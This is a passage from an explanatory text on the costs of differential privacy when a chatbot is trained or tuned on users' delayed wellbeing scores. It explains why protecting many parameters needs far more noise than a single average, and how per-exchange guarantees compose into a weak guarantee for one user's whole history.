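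Training is harder to protect than a single average because it estimates many numbers at once. The usual method limits how much each person can change the model in one step, then adds noise to every parameter. Suppose one step uses data from 20,000 users to adjust a million parameters. By a rough calculation, at a slightly looser version of ε = 1, the total privacy noise would be nearly 30 times the ordinary chance error in the update, compared with one-twentieth of the chance error for a single average. Training usually takes many steps, which adds more noise, and delayed wellbeing scores already contain very little information about individual replies.

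Private methods are more promising when a developer has only a few numbers to learn, such as the ten coefficients of a surrogate index or a single setting for how candid the chatbot should be. Anything the developer later derives from those numbers, including a model trained against the index, keeps the same protection for the survey answers, but conversations used in that training need their own protection. The guarantee would also make withdrawal less pressing, because the numbers would probably have been much the same without Ruth's data. However, the guarantee has to cover her whole history. If the developer protected each of her 300 exchanges separately at ε = 1, the guarantee for Ruth as a person could be as weak as ε = 300, which is practically no protection.
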